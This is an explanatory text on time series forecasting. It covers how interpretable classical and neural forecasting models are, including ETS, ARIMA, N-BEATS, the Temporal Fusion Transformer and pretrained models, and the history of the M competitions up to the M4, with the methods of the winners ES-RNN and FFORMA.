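Amazon's AutoGluon combines models instead of choosing one. The user supplies the series, the horizon and, if necessary, a time limit. AutoGluon trains classical models and networks such as DeepAR and PatchTST, can add the pretrained Chronos models, and scores them all on held-out windows. It then builds a weighted average by repeatedly adding the model that lowers the validation error most. A model can be added more than once, which increases its weight.

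Automatic forecasting with classical models has changed less. The R package described in tidyverts' 2026 manual, *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*, still selects ETS and ARIMA models automatically. The Python toolkit aeon now includes Petropoulos and Svetunkov's method, which takes the median of four models' forecasts.

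## What can be read from a fitted model

People use "interpretability" to mean three things, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. A planner may want to see a forecast's parts, such as a trend and a summer peak, or to know which new figure caused it to drop since last month. Anyone deciding how much to stock also needs to know how far off the forecast could be. DeepAR outputs a whole probability distribution but no trend or seasonal part, while the early smoothing rules had readable parts but gave no distribution.

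### Level, trend and season

Every number that an additive ETS model stores has a plain meaning. After January of Year 3, the bicycle shop's Holt–Winters model has a level of 39.7, a trend of about 0.3 and a January effect of −12.7. These mean that the shop sells about 40 bicycles in a typical month, that its monthly sales rise by roughly four bicycles a year, and that it sells about 13 fewer than usual in January.

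The smoothing weights show how quickly the model's estimates react to new data. If sales jump permanently by 10, simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 raises the level by 3 after one month, 6.6 after three and 8.8 after six. A planner who knows that a new cycle path caused the jump can expect the forecasts to stay too low for about half a year. A seasonal weight near zero means that the model hardly revises the seasonal pattern. A level weight near 1 is harder to interpret, because either underlying demand really shifts from month to month or the level is compensating for a trend that the model lacks.

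One can also trace a change in the forecast to the figure that caused it. The shop sold two fewer bicycles in January than the model forecast. With weights of 0.3 for the level and 0.01 for the trend, that miss lowers the forecast $h$ months ahead by

$$2\times(0.3+0.01h)$$

The forecast falls by 0.62 bicycles for February and 0.82 for December. It falls by 1.24 for next January because the January effect also drops by 0.4.

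### Why ARIMA coefficients are hard to read

The coefficient of an AR(1) is easy to explain: at 0.7, 70% of any gap from the mean survives each step. An ARIMA(2,1,2) is another matter. It predicts the next change from the last two changes, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and the last two errors, with coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Here are two such models:

| | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
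|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.12 |

Models A and B are both equivalent to an ARIMA(1,1,1) with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.3. Multiplying both sides of that model by $(1-0.4B)$ gives model A, and multiplying by $(1+0.4B)$ gives model B. Judging by the coefficients, changes appear to persist strongly in model A and barely at all in model B, yet the two models' forecasts are identical apart from the first few steps of a series. AICc would normally favour the shorter version, but a fitted model can still have factors on its two sides that nearly cancel, and then its separate coefficients mean very little.

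The way forecasts respond to a surprise is more useful. In either model, if the latest value is 10 higher than forecast, the next three forecasts rise by 12, 13 and 13.5, and the distant ones by 14. A planner can understand this without knowing the coefficients, though few programs print it by default.

The residuals, the one-step errors on the data used for fitting, show what the model has missed. They can still be correlated at seasonal lags, or their spread can grow with the level of the series, which suggests taking logarithms. Even residuals without such patterns do not guarantee good forecasts. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that errors on new data typically have a much larger variance than the residuals, because the model may be wrong or the process may change.

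Models with different parts can also produce the same forecast. Holt–Winters forecast 28 bicycles for January by adding a level, a trend and a seasonal effect. A seasonal ARIMA model, which has no level or January effect, also forecast 28 by adding the average yearly rise to last January's sales. Chatfield distinguishes a method, a rule for computing forecasts, from a model, a mathematical description of how the data arise. The parts of an ETS model explain how it computed its forecast, but they are not evidence that the shop's sales really consist of a level, a trend and a season.

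### Where a prediction interval comes from

In simple smoothing, each new error moves the level by $\alpha$ times its size. The value $h$ steps ahead is therefore today's level, plus a share of every error in between, plus one last error in full:

$$y_{T+h}=\ell_T+\alpha\left(\varepsilon_{T+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{T+h-1}\right)+\varepsilon_{T+h}$$

The forecast is $\ell_T$, so everything after it is forecast error. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their variances add up to $\sigma^2[1+(h-1)\alpha^2]$, the formula given earlier. With a weight of 0.3 and an error standard deviation of 5, as before, the standard deviation twelve steps ahead is 7.05. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the 80% interval is the forecast plus or minus 9.0.

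| Steps ahead | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | ± 6.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | ± 7.7 |
| 12 | 7.1 | ± 9.0 |
| 24 | 8.8 | ± 11.2 |

The smoothing weight strongly affects the forecast interval. At a weight of 1, the model is a random walk, and its 80% interval twelve steps ahead is plus or minus 22.

Each 80% interval covers a single month, so the chance that at least one of the next twelve months falls outside its interval is well above 20%. Intervals don't have to widen steadily. For multiplicative Holt–Winters, Chatfield reports that they tend to be wider near a seasonal peak and can narrow afterwards. Two programs can also give the same forecast but different intervals if one assumes additive errors and the other multiplicative ones.

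### When the assumptions fail

The formula for simple smoothing rests on several assumptions:

- The series has no trend or season that the model leaves out.
- The smoothing weight and the error variance are known exactly.
- The errors are independent, equally spread throughout and normally distributed.
- The future follows the same process as the past.

Chatfield considers the formula reasonable if the one-step errors show no obvious autocorrelation and the data have no other obvious features to model. Errors in estimating the parameters usually matter less than choosing the wrong model, though they can matter for series of fewer than about 50 values.

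*Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndman, Hyndsight, 2014) lists four sources of uncertainty in forecasts: the random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the data will continue. Standard intervals generally account for only the random errors, so 95% intervals from ETS may contain as few as 71% of outcomes.

A random walk with drift is one of the few cases in which the parameter uncertainty is easy to add. The estimated drift is the average of $T-1$ past changes, so its variance is $\sigma^2/(T-1)$, and $h$ steps ahead any mistake in it has grown $h$-fold:

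$$\text{Var}=h\sigma^2+\frac{h^2\sigma^2}{T-1}=h\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{T-1}\right)$$

Hyndman's example uses 50 values to forecast 40 steps ahead. At the last step, the interval that includes uncertainty about the drift is 35% wider than one that treats the drift as known. Two functions in the same R package differ in whether they include this uncertainty.

A forecaster can also base the interval on the model's past errors instead of assuming a normal distribution. Suppose a tenth of past errors were below −4 and a tenth were above 9. Then the 80% interval one step ahead runs from 4 below the forecast to 9 above it. Twelve steps ahead, the formula widens both distances by a factor of 1.41, so the interval runs from 5.6 below the forecast to 12.7 above it.

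Zaborowski and colleagues tested this and three related methods on 14,407 long monthly series from the M4, with forecasts from Theta, ETS and ARIMA. They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is proportional to the average pinball loss over all quantiles. Averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 months, every variant scored between 0.02% and 4.6% better than the standard normal intervals. Errors from the fitted history worked better than errors from repeated past forecasts in 11 of 12 comparisons, and they take far less computing. Their advantage is surprising because in-sample errors are usually too small, but the method rescales them, and each series had 72 more of them than errors from past forecasts.

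These gains are modest, partly because the methods mainly correct the shape of the error distribution. They still use the model's formula for how uncertainty grows with the horizon, and they cannot predict a change in the process.

### Networks with readable parts

A designer can build the parts of a forecast into a network. The interpretable version of N-BEATS does this by fixing the curves that its blocks may use. The blocks of the first stack can only output a polynomial of low degree, and those of the second only a sum of waves:

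$$\hat y^{\text{trend}}=\sum_{i=0}^{p}\theta_i\,t^i,\qquad \hat y^{\text{season}}=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1\rfloor}\left[a_i\cos(2\pi it)+b_i\sin(2\pi it)\right]$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to just under 1 over the horizon, and $p$ is 2 or 3. The network still sets the coefficients, but a planner can plot a smooth trend and a repeating wave that add up to the forecast. In the generic version, each of the two halves showed an arbitrary mixture of trend and season. On the M4, Oreshkin and colleagues measured an OWA of 0.798 for the readable version and 0.797 for the generic one. On tourism data the readable version was slightly worse, with an average percentage error of 18.97 against 18.47.

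The labels "trend" and "seasonal" are a little misleading. For a horizon of 18 months, the seasonal formula contains 17 independent curves, enough to fit almost any shape through 18 points, and none of its waves has a 12-month period. The two parts stay separate mainly because the trend stack comes first and removes its share from the input. The published forecasts are also medians over many networks, so the medians of the parts generally don't add up to the published forecast. Most importantly, the parts show what the forecast consists of, but not why the network produced a particular slope.

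NeuralProphet, which Triebe and co-authors described in 2021, is closer to a classical model. Its forecast is the sum of separate terms for a piecewise linear trend, seasonal cycles, holidays, external variables and an autoregression on recent values. If users add hidden layers to the autoregressive term, they can still see how much it adds to each forecast, but they can no longer read the effect of each lag from a single coefficient.

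The Temporal Fusion Transformer handles many inputs, such as prices, promotions and weather, and displays a weight for each. According to *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), a small network $g$ looks at all inputs $\Xi_t$ together with fixed facts $c$ about the series. A softmax turns its output into weights, which the model uses to combine the processed inputs $\tilde\xi_{t,j}$:

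$$v_t=\text{softmax}\left(g(\Xi_t,c)\right),\qquad \tilde\xi_t=\sum_j v_{t,j}\,\tilde\xi_{t,j}$$

A neural model might give a product's price a weight of 0.6, its recent sales 0.3 and the weekday 0.1. The weights can differ by product and day. But a weight of 0.6 does not show whether a higher price raises or lowers the forecast, or by how many units, because that also depends on how later layers transform the weighted inputs.

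### Do attention weights explain a forecast?

Transformers also produce attention weights, which people often plot to show which past months mattered. The best-known objection comes from a 2019 study of text models, in which Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. Seasonal data are prone to this problem. If the values 12 and 24 months ago were both 50, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same average as 0.2 and 0.8, so the plot could highlight either year. In deeper layers, each patch also contains information from other patches.

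Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, while a real model has to produce all its weights by one learned rule. When they trained whole models to use different weights, those weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. They also argued that an explanation can be plausible without being the only one. Their reply supports using attention as a clue, but the size of a weight still doesn't measure a month's effect on the forecast. A forecaster can check that effect by changing the month's value and running the model again.

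### Shapley values

Shapley values work on any model, because they only require running it with different inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For $n$ inputs, with $v(S)$ for the forecast when only the inputs in set $S$ are known, the share of input $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the forecast over all orders in which the inputs can be added. Suppose a model forecasts 10 sales on an ordinary weekday, 14 on a Saturday, 16 on a weekday with a promotion, and 26 on a Saturday with a promotion. The promotion adds 6 if it is added first and 12 if it is added after Saturday, so its share is 9. Saturday's share is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. Together the two shares account for the full rise of 16.

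Thirty inputs can form more than a billion possible sets, so software uses only a sample of them. It also has to replace the inputs it leaves out, often with values from other days. For a time series, this can create histories that would never occur, such as a month with 500 sales between two months with 10 each.

The retail forecaster Stephan Kolassa writes in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021) that non-experts still find Shapley values hard to interpret, and typically prefer to see the effects of the predictors added up. Shapley values do add up, but they are hard to interpret because the same promotion can have different values on different days. In the example, its value is 9 on a Saturday and 6 on a Tuesday, whereas an additive model gives it the same effect every day.

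Newer explanation tools also only need to query the model. *TimeSAE* (2026), for example, scored better than an earlier explainer on both Chronos-2 and Toto, but these scores do not measure whether a planner understands the explanation.

### Inside pretrained forecasters

A pretrained model has no coefficient for the user's series, but researchers can look for equivalent information in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined nine such models using artificial series. They trained linear formulas, called probes, to use the hidden states to recover properties such as the slope of a trend. They then made pairs of histories that had the same noise and differed in only one property, and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in a reference forecast calculated from the true process.

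A probe could usually find the property. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, it did at least 95% as well as the best estimate available to the reference. The forecasts responded much less reliably, with a median of 0.46 where 1 matches the reference. For the slope of a straight trend, some of the results were:

| Model | How well a probe reads the slope | Response of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
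| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

The slope of the input series is easy to read with a probe inside Time-MoE and Timer-XL, yet a steeper history tends to make their forecasts less steep. In TimesFM-3, the probe finds little, but the forecast responds almost perfectly to the slope. This is probably because its software removes a strong straight line before the network runs. Finding a trend inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the forecast follows it.

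The reference used information that no forecaster could have, so a score below 1 is not always a fault, but a negative score is. The failure also depends on the data. When Yang and colleagues added strong artificial trends to real series, the median response was −0.62 on readings from an electricity transformer and 0.89 on electricity use.

Other researchers try to split the hidden states into meaningful pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applies this method to a version of the original Chronos with 710 million weights. In the middle of the encoder, which reads the history, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps in level and only 45 to seasonality. Removing 64 features there raised the forecast error (CRPS) from 2.6 to 25.3. Mishra concludes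 that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

That conclusion is tentative, because Mishra could label only 17% of the features and tested removals on only one family of data sets. All 392 single-feature removals made the forecasts worse, but in the largest test, removing any one of 200 different features raised the error by almost exactly the same amount. This suggests that much of the increase came from replacing the network's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy rather than from removing the feature.

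Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found little to interpret in a small PatchTST trained on standard benchmarks. Multiplying its ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by only about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of one. Yıldırım also cites a 2025 finding by Heap and co-authors that autoencoders extract seemingly meaningful features even from transformers with random weights. A feature with a convincing label may reflect the data more than what the network has learned.

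### Explanations, corrections and trust

Kolassa argues that forecasts must be explainable so that people can correct and trust them. A retailer may run millions of forecasts a day, and a few will be badly wrong. When someone complains, the forecaster needs a better explanation than that a black box produced the number, and preferably a way to fix the forecast. Otherwise users stop trusting even the good forecasts and start changing them or making their own.

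Some corrections are simple to make in a classical model. If a planner knows that a new branch will add 10 sales a month, they can raise the level of an additive ETS model by 10, which raises every later forecast by 10. A pretrained network has no such number to change, so the planner can instead edit the history, supply the opening as an extra input if the model accepts one, or adjust the forecast afterwards. Promotions are harder to handle with any kind of model, because someone has to translate each new offer into inputs the model can use.

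There is limited evidence that explaining forecasts makes people trust them more. Kolassa cites experiments by Dietvorst and co-authors and by Prahl and Van Swol on how people react when an algorithm gives bad forecasts or advice, but these did not test whether an explanation restores trust. Retailers name explainability as a key requirement for a forecasting system, but this does not show that explanations lead them to better decisions. A persuasive explanation could do harm if it stops a planner from correcting a bad forecast.

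## Competitions from 1979 to the M4

In 1979 two researchers tested forecasting methods on a large set of real time series. Exponential smoothing beat ARIMA, and several leading statisticians did not believe the result. The argument led to a series of public contests, in which combinations of classical models did consistently well. Neural networks did badly until 2018, when a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network won the M4.

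### The 1979 study and its critics

In *Accuracy of Forecasting*, Makridakis and Hibon (1979) compared forecasting methods on 111 series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than the ARIMA procedure of Box and Jenkins. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) do not count the study as a competition because Makridakis and Hibon ran every method themselves.

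The result was hard to reconcile with theory. Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, so an analyst who can choose any ARIMA model should do at least as well if they find the right one. The result also conflicted with Paul Newbold and Clive Granger's 1974 study of 106 series, in which Box and Jenkins's procedure had done well.

In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman quotes from the discussion printed with the paper. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that ARIMA, properly applied, could be worse than so many simple methods, and suspected that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". They replied to Priestley that the evidence contradicted his theory, and advised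 Chatfield to read some psychology on bias.

Priestley assumed that each series has a true model and keeps following it. Hyndman calls this view absurd, because real data come from far more complicated processes than any model a forecaster could write down. Chatfield's complaint was easier to test, because researchers could run a new study with an expert in charge of the ARIMA models.

### The M competition

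Makridakis organised the study now known as the M competition. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the results for 24 methods, each run by a specialist. The 1,001 series came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics; 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. The specialists forecast 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years ahead.

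Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney fitted the ARIMA models. Following Box and Jenkins's procedure took more than an hour per series on average, so Andersen covered only every ninth series, 111 in all. Almost all the other methods ran without human intervention.

The simplest serious alternative to ARIMA was simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data. The researchers ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. ARIMA's average rank did not differ significantly from simple smoothing's, either over all 111 series or in any of nine subgroups, such as yearly, monthly or seasonal series. This suggests that an hour of expert work per series on ARIMA brought no large gain, although 111 series are too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

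Exponential smoothing methods that include a trend ranked significantly better than simple smoothing on the yearly series and significantly worse on the monthly ones. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when a series is very random, as monthly data and data from single firms tend to be.

Averaging six simple forecasts gave a lower mean percentage error than any of the six alone. But Everette Gardner, whose work on the damped trend came soon afterwards, pointed out that the average had no such advantage on the median percentage error or the mean squared error. Two of the six forecasts did badly on squared error, which made the average worse on that measure.

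The researchers also refitted Holt's method separately for each horizon, so the 12-month forecast used parameters chosen for forecasting 12 months ahead. They found no significant gain, although the later test on M3 series showed one at long horizons.

### The argument over the results

*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected seven commentaries from outside experts, with replies from the participants. In one commentary, Newbold complained that nearly all the methods ran without anyone thinking about the data, while real forecasters at least plot a series before forecasting it. He wanted detailed case studies instead of more contests. Robert Fildes, one of the participants, replied that most forecasting is automatic and should be, because some companies need forecasts for thousands of products every week.

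Newbold also offered an explanation of how ARIMA could lose to a method that is itself an ARIMA model. In the 1974 study, the cause was often an outlier. A single outlier can distort the autocorrelations and lead the analyst to choose the wrong model, and the standard residual check rarely revealed the problem. Exponential smoothing allows fewer such mistakes because its form is fixed in advance.

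David Pack objected that every forecast for a series started from the same date. Robert Carbone and Andersen responded by moving the forecast origin through the held-out data, which gave 1,528 one-step forecasts for the 111 series instead of 111. They compared ARIMA with AEP, an automatic method, using the mean absolute percentage error:

| | One origin per series | Many origins |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.3 | 9.8 |
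| AEP | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Carbone considered the differences minor and concluded that using a single forecast origin had not harmed the comparison. But the order of the two methods reversed, so a lead of half a percentage point, measured from one date on 111 series, was not enough to show which was better.

Robert McLaughlin measured how much the methods improved on a naive forecast. On 68 monthly series, the naive forecast had an average error of 20.0%, and the best method reduced this by 38%. Most of the improvement came from accounting for seasonality. Only six of the 15 methods he examined beat Naive2, which adjusts for the season and otherwise predicts no change.

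On Andersen's preferred measure, based on the geometric mean of the squared errors, ARIMA was slightly better than simpler methods at short horizons, and the choice of method hardly mattered at long ones. This milder conclusion was close to what Newbold and Granger had found in 1974, so part of the dispute came from the choice of error measure.

### The M2 and the M3

The second competition let forecasters use judgement. According to the University of Nicosia's *M2 competition*, it covered only 29 series, 23 of them from four companies. Participants forecast in real time from 1987, could ask the companies questions, and received an analysis of their first forecasts before making the next ones. The results resembled those of the first competition. *Forecasting Accuracy and System Complexity* (1995) cites them as further evidence that simple methods do at least as well as statistically sophisticated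 ones.

In 1998, Makridakis and Hibon ran the M3, which compared 24 methods on 3,003 business, economic, financial and demographic series of 14 to 126 observations each. They hoped to attract researchers working on neural networks and described the contest as a final attempt to settle which methods were most accurate.

Theta had the lowest sMAPE, followed by two commercial packages, ForecastPro and ForecastX. In *The M3-Competition*, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) concluded that the earlier contests' findings still held, including that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate. Hyndman points out that neither of the top two methods looked simple at the time. Nobody had yet shown that Theta was equivalent to exponential smoothing with drift, and ForecastPro used an elaborate rule to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

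Simple smoothing of seasonally adjusted data was the best method in the M competition by mean percentage error. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, later ran modern versions of several methods on the data from both contests.

| | M, sMAPE | M, MASE | M3, sMAPE | M3, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 15.3 | 1.32 | 13.1 | 1.13 |
| ETS | 15.6 | 1.35 | 13.3 | 1.16 |
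| ARIMA | 16.3 | 1.38 | 14.0 | 1.18 |
| Theta | 16.8 | 1.41 | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 15.4 | 1.46 | 13.9 | 1.31 |
| Naive2 | 16.6 | 1.52 | 15.8 | 1.40 |

A method that wins one contest can do poorly on the data from another. Theta tied for the lowest sMAPE in this table on the M3 series, but on the M series its sMAPE was higher than Naive2's. The average of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts did well on both sets by both measures.

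Automatic ARIMA was also less accurate than ETS on both sets. Makridakis and colleagues write that ARIMA improved considerably in the M3 and M4, surpassing exponential smoothing when models were selected by Akaike's criterion. But by their own scores, it beat ETS only on the M4, and narrowly, with an sMAPE of 12.7 against 12.8 and a MASE of 1.24 against 1.27.

Only one M3 entry used neural networks. It did relatively poorly, but a single entry could not show much about neural networks in general. Training networks on thousands of series took a lot of computing time in the 1990s, which discouraged other researchers from entering.

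### NN3

Sven Crone organised the NN3 competition in 2006 to give neural networks a fuller test. It used 111 monthly series from the M3, few enough for slow methods to handle, and attracted more than 60 algorithms. According to Hyndman, none outperformed the original M3 contestants. The best networks came close to the leading classical methods but needed far more computing. Many others did considerably worse.

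Hyndman's explanation at the time was that the series were too short. The longest had 126 observations, too few to fit a good network. This is a strong argument against training a separate network on each series. It applies less to global networks, and in the later tests on M3 data, a large combination of them could beat ETS and ARIMA. But the NN3 had only 111 series, which is little data for global training.

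### The M4

The M4 ran from January to May 2018 and was more than thirty times the size of the M3. Its aims, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, included testing more methods on more series and scoring prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. The 100,000 series were mostly of the familiar kinds:

| Frequency | Number of series | Shortest history |
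|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 |

Entrants received each series as a list of numbers, with its frequency and broad field, such as finance or industry. They did not learn the dates or what the numbers measured. They forecast six steps ahead for yearly data, 18 for monthly and 48 for hourly.

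Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, shows entrants a provisional ranking while they work. In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Hyndman regretted that the M4 would not provide this feedback, which tends to improve entries. But the lack of feedback prevented entrants from adjusting their methods to the test data.

The contest drew 248 individuals and teams from 48 countries, about 50 of whom submitted a full set of forecasts. The organisers added benchmarks, including the naive rules, ETS, ARIMA, Theta and two simple neural networks. Their main benchmark was Comb, the average of three exponential smoothing forecasts. Here are some of the final scores:

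| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| ES-RNN (first) | 0.821 |
| FFORMA (second) | 0.838 |
| Median of four classical models (sixth) | 0.848 |
| Theta | 0.897 |
| Comb | 0.898 |
| ARIMA | 0.903 |
| ETS | 0.908 |
| Best entry using only machine learning | 0.915 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |

The classical models' errors were within about 1% of one another, so the M4 gave no strong reason to prefer Theta, ARIMA or ETS. Taking the median of four classical forecasts made a larger difference. Its error was 5% lower than that of Theta, the best single model in the table, and only 1% higher than FFORMA's. According to the University of Nicosia, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical models.

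Six entries used only machine learning. None of them beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2, a rule with no fitted trend. That entry was less than 1% behind ETS.

Makridakis and colleagues suggest several reasons in *Forecasting in social settings*. Machine-learning methods have many parameters, while most M4 histories have at most a few hundred observations. Researchers also have to make many design choices without a standard procedure. They also note that networks had already done well on large collections of similar series, such as Amazon's product sales. The M4 series came from many unrelated sources.

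The two leading methods were also the first that the organisers knew of whose 95% prediction intervals contained about 95% of the outcomes. On the M and M3 data, intervals from automatic ETS and ARIMA had contained as few as 77% at some horizons.

This accuracy took a lot of computing. The organisers reran most of the methods on the same hardware, and SAS, a software company, reports that the naive forecast took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series, while ES-RNN took 6 days and FFORMA took 32 days.

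### How ES-RNN works

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, built the winning method after finding that neither family was satisfactory alone. Exponential smoothing cannot learn from other series. According to *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), networks trained on many series average their responses too much, so their forecasts are not specific enough to each series.

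ES-RNN gives each job to the part that does it better. For monthly, quarterly and weekly data, its first part is a simplified form of multiplicative Holt–Winters:

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+m}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t$$

The level is $\ell_t$ and the seasonal factor is $s_t$. Each series has its own smoothing weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its own starting seasonal factors. The smoothing model has no trend term because the network supplies the trend.

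Suppose the bicycle shop's level was 40 in December, its January factor is 0.7, and the smoothing weights are 0.3 for the level and 0.2 for the seasonal factor. In January it sells 26 bicycles. Dividing by 0.7 gives seasonally adjusted sales of 37.1, so the level falls to 0.3 × 37.1 + 0.7 × 40 = 39.1. Actual sales were 0.66 times the new level, which lowers the factor for next January from 0.70 to 0.69.

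The second part is a recurrent network that all series of the same frequency share. It receives the series' field and a window of recent values covering at least one full seasonal cycle. The software divides each value in the window by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm. After seasonal adjustment, a month equal to the latest level becomes 0, and a month 10% above it becomes about 0.095. This makes the inputs similar for shops of any size and seasonal pattern.

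For monthly data, the network returns 18 numbers, one for each step of the horizon. The software then reverses the preparation:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=e^{\,z_h}\;\ell_T\;s_{T+h}$$

Here $z_h$ is the network's output for step $h$. If the output for June is 0.02 and June's factor is 1.4, the forecast is 1.02 × 39.1 × 1.4, or about 56 bicycles. An output of 0.02 means the network forecasts an underlying level about 2% higher by June. Because each step has its own output, the trend doesn't have to be a straight line, as it is in Holt's method.

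Gradient descent uses each forecast error to adjust the shared network weights together with that series' smoothing weights and starting seasonal factors. On the next pass through the data, the software recomputes every level and seasonal factor with the new values, so the network's inputs also change. Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own, two smoothing weights and 12 starting factors, so the 48,000 monthly series have 672,000 in addition to the shared network's weights.

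The usual alternative is to remove the seasonal pattern before training a network. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives two reasons against this. Standard seasonal adjustment is likely to be least accurate near the end of a series, where accuracy matters most for the forecast, and it was not designed to prepare data for a network. Smyl had tried this approach on the M3, where the networks beat classical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones, which needed seasonal adjustment.

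The network consists of LSTM layers, including dilated layers, which use the state from several steps back instead of the previous step's. For monthly data, the four layers look back 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps, so the last one connects each month directly with the same month a year earlier. Ordinary LSTM layers performed slightly worse, and networks without recurrence performed clearly worse.

Smyl's forecasts also tended to be too high at first, probably because the network learned from logarithms while the contest scored the original values. Smyl corrected this by using a pinball loss with $\tau$ slightly below 0.5, typically 0.45 to 0.49, which lowered the forecasts a little.

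The second problem was that the level sometimes followed seasonal movements that the factors should have captured, and the network then overfitted them. Smyl added a penalty for abrupt changes in the level's growth rate:

$$\lambda\times\text{average of }(d_{t+1}-d_t)^2,\qquad d_t=\log\frac{\ell_{t+1}}{\ell_t}$$

The penalty is zero for a level that grows by a steady 1% a month and large for one that rises and falls with the seasons. Smyl thinks the method might not have won without this penalty.

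Smyl averaged forecasts at several stages to produce the submission. Smyl trained each system six to nine times from different random starting weights and averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes of each run. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, Smyl also trained several networks side by side, assigned each series to the networks that had forecast it best, and averaged their forecasts. In earlier work on the M3's monthly series, this last step had improved accuracy by about 3%, though not reliably.

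ES-RNN was nearly 10% more accurate than Comb by sMAPE. The winner of the M3 had beaten the same benchmark by about 4%. ES-RNN combined smoothing equations, learning across series and averaging, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

ES-RNN did poorly on daily and weekly series, which made up less than 5% of the data. Smyl later found that training had stopped before the smoothing weights settled. When these weights were allowed to change three times as fast as the network's weights, ES-RNN matched the best benchmarks on the daily and weekly series.

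### How FFORMA works

The runner-up used machine learning to combine forecasts from standard methods such as ARIMA, ETS, Theta and the naive rules. Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos, Rob Hyndman and Thiyanga Talagala called it FFORMA, for feature-based forecast model averaging. The University of Nicosia counts seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method in the combination.

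Training starts by removing the end of each series. Every method forecasts the removed part, and the software records each method's error. The software also computes features of the remaining history, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and its autocorrelations. Boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small sets of if-then rules, then learn to turn these features into weights.

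For a series with features $x$, the trees give each method $m$ a score $g_m(x)$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_m(x)=\frac{e^{g_m(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}},\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_i\sum_m w_m(x_i)\,E_{im}$$

$E_{im}$ is the error of method $m$ on series $i$. Suppose ETS has an error of 0.8 on strongly seasonal series and the naive forecast has an error of 1.2. Equal weights give a loss of 1.0, while a weight of 0.9 on ETS and 0.1 on the naive forecast gives 0.84. The trees therefore learn to give ETS more weight when the features indicate strong seasonality.

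To forecast a new series, the software computes the series' features and the methods' weights, runs all the methods and takes the weighted average of their forecasts. If three methods have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Forecasts of 100, 110 and 120 then combine to about 106.

Like ES-RNN, FFORMA is partly global and partly local, but in a different way. It fits the classical models to each series separately and learns the rule for weighting them from the whole collection. The weights for a short series can therefore reflect how the methods performed on thousands of similar series.

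FFORMA also did well on older data. In the comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, its sMAPE was 14.4 on the M series and 12.6 on the M3 series, lower than that of every method in the earlier table. By MASE, however, it was only slightly more accurate on the M3 series than a plain average of ETS and ARIMA, which is much easier to compute (1.11 against 1.13). The gap was wider on the M4 series, at 1.17 against 1.22.

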